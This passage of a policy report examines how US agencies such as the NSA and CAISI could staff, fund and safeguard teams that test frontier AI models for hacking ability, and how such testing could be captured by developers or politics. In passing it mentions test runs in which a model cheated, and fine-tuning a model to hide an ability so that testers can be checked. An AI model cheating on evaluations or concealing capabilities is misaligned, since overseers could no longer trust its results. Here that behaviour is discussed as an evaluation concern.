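The comparison with Britain makes the Mythos case more informative than the American episode alone, but it is still a single, unusual case. The developer was fighting the Pentagon in court, and much of the public information comes from unnamed officials. Hacking is also easier to test than most dangers. If the model's new skill had been designing pathogens, the government would have needed biologists with clearances as well as model testers, and a lack of expertise might have caused far more of the delay.

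The case suggests that expertise mattered when somebody had to interpret a result, such as whether a model could take over a network or whether a fix worked. It made no visible difference when decision-makers were not required to consult experts. Neither a civilian institute nor the NSA can impose that requirement across the government, but an agency's director can impose it within the agency by barring the use of any model until a named tester has reported on it.

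## What an in-house team costs, and whether it can be hired

A director who bars every model until a named tester has reported on it must first hire the testers. The cost is manageable, at about $18 million a year for a team of 40 by the most detailed public estimate. Recruiting is harder because AI companies pay several times what the government can, clearances take months, and American intelligence agencies have recently lost thousands of employees.

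### Pricing a team

IFP published its estimate in May 2026 to argue for a bigger CAISI budget. To estimate how many people each of the center's tasks would need, it talked to members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by about 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's budget, to get an all-in cost of about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then increases that total by 18 percent, of which 10 points are for contracts with outside specialists and 8 are for computing. A team of N people therefore costs N × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 a year, or about $454,000 per person.

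At that rate, the $26 million a year that IFP proposes for a "limited" CAISI would pay for about 57 people, and the $84 million for an "equipped" one would pay for about 185. The limited center would run its core tests on new models and set baseline standards. The equipped one would test more widely and more often, and would help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the limited budget, but it prepared the request before Mythos appeared.

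A defense agency would not need everything in the larger budget, which includes about $10 million for distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry. The table applies the same method to a team of 40. It also shows the cost if ten of them were senior specialists at $1 million each, which is closer to what an AI company spends.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | All 40 at $350,000 | Ten at $1 million, 30 at $350,000 |
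|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14.00 | 20.50 |
| Overhead, 10% of staff | 1.40 | 2.05 |
| Staff and overhead | 15.40 | 22.55 |
| Contracts, 10% of staff and overhead | 1.54 | 2.26 |
| Computing, 8% of staff and overhead | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| Total | 18.17 | 26.61 |

The ten specialists add $8.4 million to the estimate, but only $6.5 million of that is the extra cost of employing them. The other $1.9 million appears because the method scales overhead, contracts and computing with pay. Higher pay doesn't increase the amount of computing a team needs, so an agency could probably manage with about $25 million.

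The computing share is the weakest assumption, because IFP gives no basis for the 8 percent. For this team it comes to $1.23 million a year. That would pay for a great many runs of UK AISI's short hacking tasks, at about $10 each, but only about a dozen searches like Anthropic's for an attack on HAWK, which cost about $100,000. The budget also has to cover fine-tuning large open-weight models. If computing took 30 percent, the 40-person team would cost $21.6 million. If computing cost as much as staff and overhead combined, the total would be $32.3 million.

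IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who write them can move on to other work. Hacking tests have become outdated much faster. Several other models completed UK AISI's simulated company network within months of the first. An agency should expect to keep paying people to write harder tests.

The 1.8 multiplier comes from a civilian standards agency, which needs laboratories but few guarded rooms for Top Secret work. A service that already has such rooms would pay little extra, while one that had to build them could spend millions before its first test. IFP concedes that using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff. Even if several of these assumptions are wrong, the team probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year rather than hundreds of millions.

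### The price of training a frontier model

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Researchers at Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. One billion dollars would pay for the 40-person team for 55 years.

Anthropic has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing. That figure includes computers to serve customers, so it isn't the price of a model, but it gives an idea of the spending an agency would be competing with if it tried to stay at the frontier.

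An agency that trained one frontier model a year to keep its engineers in practice would therefore spend at least 50 times as much as one that only tested models. Meeting a modest version of the strong claim would cost much less. The ten specialists in the table could be engineers who have trained frontier models at a company, and they could practice on small models. Even with an extra $10 million for computing, the whole team would cost less than $40 million a year.

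### From candidate to cleared tester

Few people are experts in both AI and a second subject, but Horizon tells potential applicants that the government has just as much need for people who know one field and will learn another quickly. An agency could apply this advice to its own staff. The NSA already employs skilled hackers with clearances, and a good one could probably learn to run models and elicit their capabilities within months. Existing employees may be the fastest source of testers, as long as someone is there to teach them.

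The government's national security workforce is fairly old. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, said at a conference in October that the average age was 47, only 10 percent of employees were under 30, and 13.5 percent could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

Agencies are also trying to get former employees back. A former official said the NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders", according to a Washington Post report relayed by Francis (2026) in *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, has reversed course even faster. It announced a 30% staff cut in July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*),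 and by November its new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the dismissed staff to return, according to an NBC News story summarized in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Former employees know the missions and the buildings, but many will need to learn how to test an AI model, and some will be wary of an employer that has just dismissed them.

#### Pay

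Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is about $1.3 million a year per employee. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's total, according to a Business Insider breakdown covering 5,300 employees, relayed in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). Without stock, the company spends about $450,000 a year per employee on salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These averages include office staff as well as researchers, so a senior researcher probably costs far more.

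The government cannot offer stock, and it caps salaries. IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders above the ordinary maximum, and points to special categories for senior scientists and to jobs outside the normal civil service rules. These exceptions usually add tens of thousands of dollars to a salary, far too little to close the gap. By IFP's multiplier, a total cost of $1 million implies a salary of about $556,000, well above the president's $400,000. Unless Congress created a new pay scale, the ten specialists in the table would therefore probably have to work for a contractor or research center, or come on loan from an employer that kept paying them.

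UK AISI is the best evidence that an employer can recruit good testers without matching company pay. It built a technical staff of more than 100, although its job advertisements in 2025 offered the most senior researchers about £145,000 ($189,000 at $1.30 to the pound), slightly less than the American maximum. That figure includes an allowance for technical skill on top of the ordinary civil service salary.

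Besides their pay, recruits to the institute get to test unreleased models from several companies, publish much of their work, and see ministers act on it. London salaries are also generally lower than those in San Francisco, so a researcher who is settled in Britain gives up less. An intelligence service can offer early access to models and interesting problems, but very little publication. Britain's success suggests that the federal pay ceiling would not prevent an agency from hiring these researchers, but it is weaker evidence that the NSA could recruit as well as UK AISI does at the same salary.

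#### Clearances

An applicant who accepts the pay may still wait nine to 18 months to see secret test questions if the agency starts the background investigation only after making an offer. At the pace of early 2026, a leading developer would release five to 11 frontier models in that time.

Agencies probably lose some of their best candidates during the wait for a security clearance, since a company can make an offer in weeks. An agency can reduce the loss by putting recruits to work while they wait. Recruits need no clearance to fine-tune an open-weight model or build a practice network, and the agency can see how good they are before it gives them access to secrets. This requires unclassified offices and computers, which are scarce at some intelligence services.

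### Keeping the people it hires

Work on a classified network is slower and more isolated than work at an AI company. Testers leave their phones outside and have no ordinary internet connection. If they need a free software library that takes a minute to install on an ordinary computer, someone may have to review it and carry it in.

The newest models also reach government staff late. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and federal customers got it the following month through an approved cloud service, DiMolfetta reported. As of June, the NSA and Cyber Command were still studying how to run leading commercial models safely on their most highly classified systems, according to Horizon. A researcher used to having AI agents write test software overnight may have to use an older agent or write the software by hand.

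An agency can avoid much of this frustration because most of an evaluation is not secret. A team can build its practice network and find the best way to elicit a model's capabilities on ordinary computers, then take the finished test into the secure building and add the classified parts. Researchers can also publish some of the unclassified work, which helps them keep a professional reputation.

Politics and uncertainty about pay are harder to manage. The NSA shed around 2,000 people in 2025 to meet a target from the Trump administration, according to Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025). The size of the agency's workforce is classified, but if a Maryland state fact sheet's figure of 39,000 is right, the NSA lost about 5 percent of its staff. Some were fired, some quit, and others accepted an offer to resign early with several more months of pay.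 People with good prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept such an offer, so the agency may have lost a larger share of its technical skill than of its staff.

President Trump also fired the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, after pressure from the activist Laura Loomer. The Record reports that the agency went almost a year without settled leadership but has been calmer since new leaders took over in early 2026.

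Military staff have also had to worry about their pay, because the Pentagon planned a new incentive payment for cyber skills that would have left some of them earning less. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, reported that in October, days before the launch, the Pentagon let the armed services keep their existing payments for another year. A specialist deciding whether to stay now knows that the question of pay cuts will come up again in 2027.

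Because replacements take so long to arrive, the agency needs far fewer of them in process if people stay longer. Suppose testers stay for an average of two years after they start secret work, and each replacement takes a year to hire and clear. To keep 40 people working, the agency must have another 20 being hired or cleared at any time. If the average stay rises to four years, it needs only ten. Paying each of the 40 an annual retention bonus of $50,000 would cost $2 million a year, which would be well worth it if it lengthened stays by anything like that much.

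### How small a team can be

One good tester can read a company's report and ask awkward questions about it, but nobody checks that person's own work, and the agency loses all its expertise if they leave. If each tester has a one-in-four chance of leaving in a given year, a team of three who decide independently has less than a 2 percent chance of losing everyone that year, although it has a 58 percent chance of losing at least one.

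The team sizes in the next table are estimates based on the jobs that must be done at the same time. The costs are calculated with IFP's method.

| Team | What it can reasonably do | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people | Question outside results, run spot checks, look after logs and model copies | $1.4 million |
| 8 people | Run full tests in one field, such as hacking, and attack each new version of a deployed system | $3.6 million |
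| 20 people | Cover several fields, or add fine-tuning and the study of internals | $9.1 million |
| 40 people | Do all of this for several models at once, with people to spare for an incident | $18.2 million |

A team needs at least about eight people to do its own testing from start to finish. They have to write tasks, maintain the practice network, elicit the model's capabilities and read transcripts, and the team needs at least one subject expert and someone to cover for absences. CAISI offers a rough check on the next size up. It covered several fields with just over 20 staff in late 2025, though it also had help from other agencies.

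AI agents are making smaller teams more useful, as the attack on HAWK showed. But people still have to check the results, so an agency needs a team large enough to do that.

Computing costs don't shrink in proportion to the team either. For three people, IFP's 8 percent comes to about $92,000 a year, less than the cost of a single search like the one on HAWK. An agency that wants a small team to do more than read reports should base its computing budget on the tests it plans to run rather than on its payroll.

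### What the NSA and the White House have set up

The NSA already has something like the team priced above, its AI Security Center, which it has renamed to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists the center's three aims: to detect and counter weaknesses in AI systems, to work with industry and other experts, and to develop and promote good security practices. The agency defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

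That description is mostly about defending AI from attackers. Deciding whether a model is dangerously good at hacking takes different tests, and the June executive order gave the NSA that task as well. According to Horizon, the center also works with CAISI on evaluations and advises on the study of commercial models for highly classified systems. NSPM-11 directs it to help willing companies protect their technology, including from rivals who train a cheaper copy on a model's answers. This could involve joint red-teaming, vetting companies' staff and securing their data centers. The NSA does not publish the center's size, so outsiders can't tell whether it has enough people for all these jobs.

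The NSA began a large reorganization in September 2026. General Joshua Rudd, its director since March, is replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that Rudd gave the agency 30 days to start the changes and that the centers should be fully working by January 2027. The agency had already chosen a head for the AI center.

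A separate AI center could help recruit and retain testers, because it would give them their own leader, who understood their work and could argue for their budget. But as of September, the NSA had not decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the AI Security Center. Testers could go months without knowing whom they work for, while the agency has to judge new models within 30 days.

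The NSA's record with reorganizations is poor. About a decade ago it combined its offensive and defensive work, which current and former officials told Matishak had failed and created more confusion. It began another reorganization around the start of Trump's second term, then abandoned it. A former official quoted by Francis says Rudd admitted that leaders did not know how they would carry out the latest reorganization, and so would "rush into reversible decisions". Nakasone thinks an overhaul is probably necessary but that its success depends on how the agency carries it out.

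The "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force of senior officials, not a new corps of experts. In September Trump suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, a military branch, though Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, found few details about its mission or authority. By October 4, when Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, the idea had become a group to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, Scott Kupor. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

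The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. Clayton has many other duties, and in November he also agreed to run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a new director (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026).

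A group like this could make testers easier to hire, though it can't test a model itself. Kupor's agency writes many federal hiring rules, and Clayton and Michael have authority over much of the workforce that needs testers. They could agree, for example, that a tester cleared by one intelligence service can start work at another within days. Trump's public description of the Force does not mention hiring.

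### One shared team or several

Horizon's survey of who works on AI security covers the White House, the Treasury, the NSA and the rest of the Pentagon, the Commerce, Energy, State and Homeland Security departments, and the other intelligence agencies. Several of them could argue for having their own testers. If five agencies each built a team of 40, they would spend about $91 million a year, more than the equipped CAISI that IFP describes would cost.

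The bigger problem is finding the 200 people the agencies would need. They would all be recruiting from the same small pool of citizens who can get clearances, and would probably end up hiring from each other and from CAISI.

Suppose instead that the government had one shared team of 40, and five agencies each had eight people of their own. That would take 80 people and cost about $36 million a year. With three people at each agency, it would take 55 people and cost $25 million. The shared team would test what a model can do in general, and the agencies' own staff would test it on their networks and missions.

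IFP notes that agencies could already pay for shared work by buying evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act. A paying agency can specify what it needs and by when, which gives it more influence than it has as a reader of CAISI's reports. IFP regards such purchases as a stopgap because they would not bring in enough money to run even a limited center. They would also make the shared team's income uncertain, so it would have trouble keeping staff if it couldn't promise them a job next year.

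The best argument for some duplication is that a shared team can fail every agency at once. It may miss something, lose its leaders or its access, or have too few people when several agencies face an incident in the same week. A second full team would protect against these failures but cost $18 million and take 40 scarce people away from other work. Spot checks by the agencies' own staff and copies of the shared team's test software would give the agencies much of the same protection for far less.

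The case for a full second team is strongest at the NSA, because of its secret knowledge and its role in designating models. It is weak at an agency that mainly wants a model to summarize documents. That agency might need three people, and might hire better ones if they could spend part of each year with the shared team, where they would see more models and have colleagues to learn from.

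## Capture and conflicts of interest

An agency can hire good testers, give them time and computing power, and still get results that favor AI developers. The testers may hope to work for a developer, learn most of what they know from its engineers, or come to see its models as its staff do. The agency may also have its own reasons to prefer a particular result.

### Four routes to capture

The economist George Stigler put forward the best-known theory of capture in 1971. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit, though his 1971 article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, explains that a few companies with a great deal at stake can organize more easily than millions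 of consumers, and can then lobby, pay for election campaigns and give politicians jobs when they leave office. In another article for ProMarket, Coglianese objects that Stigler overclaimed by saying that industries get the regulation they want as a rule.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the 2008 crash. He thinks that information and a shared outlook mattered as well as money and careers. All four could also distort a judgement about an AI model.

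Financial dependence can weaken oversight. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded partly by fees from the banks it supervised, seemingly tried to attract more banks by promising lax regulation. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer's fees could similarly make its tests less demanding by giving the model a small token budget. It could then truthfully report that the model had not taken over a practice network, without having tested enough to learn whether the model could.

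Many test results leave room for interpretation, so a tester who hopes for a job at a developer could favor the company without falsifying anything. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Such a tester could choose the figure the company preferred and defend it on technical grounds.

Depending on a company's data is a problem when an agency can't review it skeptically. Before 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, which allowed them to borrow more. An official who approves an AI model because its developer's tests went well is in much the same position. Too much information can also overwhelm an agency. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American rulemaking encourages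 participants to submit too much because neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter it. A developer could hand over thousands of transcripts in the last week of a 30-day review, leaving a team of three with time to read only the company's summary.

Officials can share the industry's outlook without acting in bad faith. In ProMarket's account, Kwak found that regulators are more easily persuaded by people from their own group, people of higher status and people they know. A government tester who regards a famous laboratory's researchers as the best in the field may believe them when they blame an alarming result on a software fault. Someone from a company that worries a great deal about catastrophe may instead overrate a model's dangers, and a developer that sells its model for cyberdefense may welcome a frightening score.

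Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: fast innovation, an information gap between industry and government, and resources concentrated in few hands.

### What counts as evidence of capture

People suspect capture much more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see it behind almost any regulatory failure. They define capture as an industry repeatedly directing regulation, by its own intent and action, away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest in terms that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused at least part of the move.

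In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railroad president in a letter that the new federal railroad commission would take the railroads' view as it grew older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome.

By this standard, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the industry set out to create it. Kwak accepts that he can't prove the banks captured their regulators, since many of the policies had plausible public justifications at the time. He asks instead how the banks kept getting their way. An agency choosing its safeguards can be similarly practical and order a second test when there is a plausible risk of capture, though it needs proof before it accuses a tester.

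Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains from the regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. A testing team that somewhat underrates one company's models but still finds serious flaws is worth reforming. If the team's reports lead commanders to trust a model that will fail them, the agency would be better off without them.

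Most of the finance professionals questioned for CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?*, who included general counsels and chief risk officers, thought the danger of capture was exaggerated and considered regular contact between regulators and industry vital. They have an interest in saying so, but they are right that contact is useful. ARC Prize and CAISI both got more accurate scores after a developer told them how to set up its model.

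### The conflict in each arrangement

Every supplier of expertise is exposed to at least one of these routes. The table gives the most likely problem for each supplier, judged from its incentives rather than from past events.

| Arrangement | Main route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | Money, information | They test what the model does well |
| A civilian institute | Information, careers | It softens a report to keep its voluntary access to models |
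| An auditor the developer pays | Money | It asks a narrow question that the model will pass |
| A federally funded research center | Money from the agency | It avoids criticizing a model the agency likes |
| Reservists and short-term appointees | Careers, shared outlook | They go easy on an employer or hard on its rival |
| The agency's own team | Careers, information, shared outlook | It trusts the people who taught it to use the model |

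Company money is the smallest danger for an in-house team, because the government pays its salaries, but personal ties and shared assumptions can still bias its judgment. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, describes the Anthropic engineers at the NSA as working directly with its officials. People who work together every day get to know and respect each other, and NSA staff may also adopt the engineers' view of which failures matter.

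An agency can limit capture by separating the people who use a model from the people who test it. The users could work freely with the company's engineers, while the testers would send the company written questions and keep the answers on file. The testers would learn the model's quirks more slowly, which is a real drawback during a 30-day review.

### People who move between companies and government

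Several people have moved between government and AI developers. Insurance Journal reports that Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI under its original name when it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, later joined Anthropic. Paul Nakasone went from running the NSA to OpenAI's board. In the other direction, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns came from Anthropic to lead the center before the White House removed him. None of these moves is evidence that anyone changed a test result, but testers can see from them that a job at a developer is a realistic next step.

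Industry figures also advise the president. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In June, Horizon listed the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the council's members. In November, ABC News carried a White House statement that Trump had commissioned a report from the council on AI's risks. The members know the industry well, but some would lose money if the government slowed it down in response to those risks.

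Sacks's part in the June executive order is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's tests. He reportedly led the opposition to a 90-day review. He welcomed the cut to 30 days because, as Breaking Defense quotes him, it lets AI laboratories comply "without delaying new model releases". The industry clearly benefited. But 30 days is enough for a first test of hacking ability, and a president could honestly believe that longer delays would help China. The episode shows influence but does not prove capture.

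An agency could avoid some of these conflicts by refusing to hire anyone from a frontier developer. The usual objection is that this would exclude most of the people who can do the work. *Both eyes open* (2023), which proposes a market of competing private regulators, similarly argues that the people qualified to regulate an industry are often those qualified to work in it. European antitrust enforcement is a partial counterexample. Private practitioners seldom move into public office there, especially at senior levels, and ProMarket judges the risk of cultural capture to be somewhat lower than in the United States. But frontier AI changes too quickly for officials to learn it inside government, as they can with antitrust law.

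The reply is strongest for specialists in how companies train their newest models, because few people have that knowledge. It is weaker for ordinary testers, since a skilled NSA hacker can learn to elicit a model's abilities without having worked for a developer. An agency could therefore hire some people from companies and still keep them a minority.

An agency should also avoid hiring too many people from the same AI company. If two members of a three-person team came from Anthropic and had to stay out of decisions about its models, only one person would be left to do the work, and nobody would check that person's results. An eight-person team with three former Anthropic employees would still have five people available. Former employees who still own shares in their old company are harder to place, because their conflict of interest extends to rivals' models.

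### When the agency wants to use what it judges

The NSA breaks into foreign networks, and a model that is dangerously good at hacking could help it do so, which gives the agency a conflict of interest separate from any over companies' money or jobs. The June executive order requires agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary. Semafor relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos for hacking, but Small Wars Journal (2026), summarizing a Financial Times story, cautioned that nobody had confirmed its use in offensive missions.

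This interest could bias a judgement in either direction. The order's voluntary early access applies to covered frontier models, so the NSA's director has a reason to set the threshold low, which would give the agency early access to more models. But an agency that depends on a model may not want to draw attention to the model's dangers, because another department might then restrict it. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order in June.

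The agency also has an interest in who else gets the model. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, points out that faster discovery of software flaws could leave governments with fewer to exploit. If banks and software companies use a strong model to fix their systems, the NSA will lose some of its ways into foreign networks. An official who thought only about spying might prefer to limit the model to a small group of partners.

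#### How the government decides whether to reveal a flaw

The United States already has a procedure for a similar conflict, which arises when an agency finds a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. The agency can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The NSA faces this choice whenever one of its tests turns up a new flaw. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the agency has reportedly run Mythos against Microsoft's software, which much of the government's own work runs on.

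According to OODA Loop, in the early 2000s the NSA's director decided whether to keep a security flaw secret, using an internal process that weighed the intelligence the agency would gain or lose. No procedure involved other agencies until 2010. Under what is now the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies submit certain kinds of flaws to an Equities Review Board, which includes agencies that protect networks, as well as the State and Commerce departments. The board must regularly reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret. In 2017 the White House published part of the board's charter so that the public could see who takes part, but it kept many of the flaws secret.

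The process has not always worked as presidents intended. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools that exploited flaws in network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey (2022) concluded that the NSA had probably not broken the president's policy by keeping those flaws secret, but had almost certainly violated its intent. He thought the process needed strengthening but was not hopelessly broken. Before the leak, he had estimated that the government probably kept fewer than ten zero-days each year.

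AI could overwhelm a board that reviews flaws one at a time. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will discover so many flaws. If government teams submitted 1,000 flaws in a year and the board spent an hour on each, it would spend about half the working year in meetings.

AI testing has no publicly known equivalent of this board. The existing process could handle a new flaw that a model finds during a test, but it doesn't cover how the model itself is judged. The NSA's director has to consult other officials before designating a model, but then decides alone. This is closer to how the NSA handled flaws in the early 2000s than to a joint decision. The executive order published in the Federal Register also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The NSA advises on it, but the order has no rule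 for a flaw that the NSA would rather keep secret.

### The secret benchmark

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, objects that developers cannot see or contest the benchmark the NSA's director uses. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects designation to work as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that civilian regulators normally conduct.

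Some of this secrecy is justified. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Publication would also let developers train their models on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless. Secrecy also offers some protection against capture, since companies can't lobby to remove questions they haven't seen.

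But outsiders can't see whether the NSA treats one company more leniently than another. Hickok, who leads a group that campaigns for accountable AI, criticizes the order because it doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. The Federation of American Scientists adds that no qualified outsider can catch the NSA's mistakes.

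The NSA could answer much of the objection while keeping the test questions secret. It could publish the number of tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts and how it handles cheating. It could also show a company's cleared employees the transcripts for their own model and let them request a second test. Publishing the exact threshold is riskier, because a developer could keep a model's score just below it. A small developer with no cleared staff would still have to trust the result.

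The government helps choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model, but the order contains no public criteria for choosing them. A bank or software company that the government left out could not tell whether it had failed a security check or lacked political connections. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the qualifications, which it could do without revealing anything about the benchmark.

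### Political pressure

A president can distort a judgement even if no company asked for it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the 2025 dismissals of NSA leaders as politically motivated. Testers who have seen a director dismissed for political reasons may hesitate to report findings the White House won't like. Their caution could hurt a company as easily as help it. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation damaged Anthropic, which is nearly the opposite of what capture by Anthropic would have done.

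The two problems can overlap. The Brennan Center, which is strongly critical of the administration, notes that some developers made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Companies can also make their case directly to senior officials. Mitchell reported that Anthropic's chief executive discussed government use of Mythos with the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary days before news broke that the NSA was using the model. Such a meeting may be entirely proper, but it doesn't include the testers.

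Barring testers from joining a developer for a year can reduce industry influence, but it does nothing about pressure from the White House. A record of the original test result helps against both, provided that somebody outside the president's control can read it.

### Safeguards and how they fail

| Safeguard | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Fewer people for each test | Officials grant waivers routinely |
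| Cooling-off period | Recruits turn the job down | Leavers go to a developer's contractors instead |
| Two teams testing separately | Money, and part of the 30 days | Their results match too closely |
| Seeded faults | Skilled staff must prepare them | Testers find planted faults but miss real ones |
| Reports to Congress | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Reports contain no numbers, and nobody asks for any |
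| Delayed publication | Some help to attackers | The agency extends every deadline |

Recusal keeps a tester away from decisions about a former employer's models. Federal conflict-of-interest law already covers financial interests, but an agency can extend recusal to friendships and pending job applications. Informal contact is harder to control, because in a small office a recused tester will probably hear about the result and may comment on it over lunch.

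A cooling-off period stops testers from joining a company soon after judging its models. Paying them during the wait would be fairly cheap. If ten members of a 40-person team left each year and all went to developers, a year's salary for each at the top of the ordinary federal scale would cost about $2 million. Six months might be enough to protect secrets about unreleased models, since at the pace of early 2026 a leading developer would release three or four new models in that time. The wait would do less to keep testers from favoring a company they hope to join, because they could still take a job there afterward.

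Separate teams can catch errors of every kind, but only if they work independently. If a model has a 30 percent chance of taking over a practice network on each attempt, and each team runs ten attempts, the two teams would report the same number of successes only about one time in five. If their numbers match repeatedly, one team is probably copying the other, or both are relying on the developer's results.

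The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers as separate assessors, while the agencies still make the final decision. The centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, but because the Pentagon sponsors them, they would protect better against industry's influence than against the NSA's own interests. A second test by CAISI would be a more convincing check on the NSA, as long as the White House did not interfere with the findings.

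A colleague can check the testers by slipping transcripts with known cheating into a batch, or by fine-tuning an open-weight model to hide an ability and seeing whether the team finds it. If testers normally catch 80 percent of such planted faults, they would find 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3 percent of the time by chance, so a result that low deserves an explanation. To detect favoritism, the colleague can give the team similar transcripts under different companies' names and compare how often the testers report a problem. These checks only cover what testers notice, so they would miss a supervisor who softened the report afterwards.

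Congress can help with that last problem. The intelligence committees can read classified material, so an agency could send them each original test result, the final decision, and any objections from the officials the director consulted. If members saw that decisions repeatedly differed from the test results without explanation, they could call the testers to a hearing. But companies also give money to members of Congress, one of the routes Kwak describes. The new majorities that take office in January 2027 may be more willing to press the administration than those they replace, but a future Congress may be less willing.

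Delayed publication lets outside researchers check old results after companies have fixed the flaws. An agency could commit to releasing a summary six months after each test unless a named official gives a signed reason for waiting. It should also publish results for American and foreign models on the same terms. Someone who reads only CAISI's recent reports on Chinese models can't tell whether American models did better or whether officials withheld bad results.
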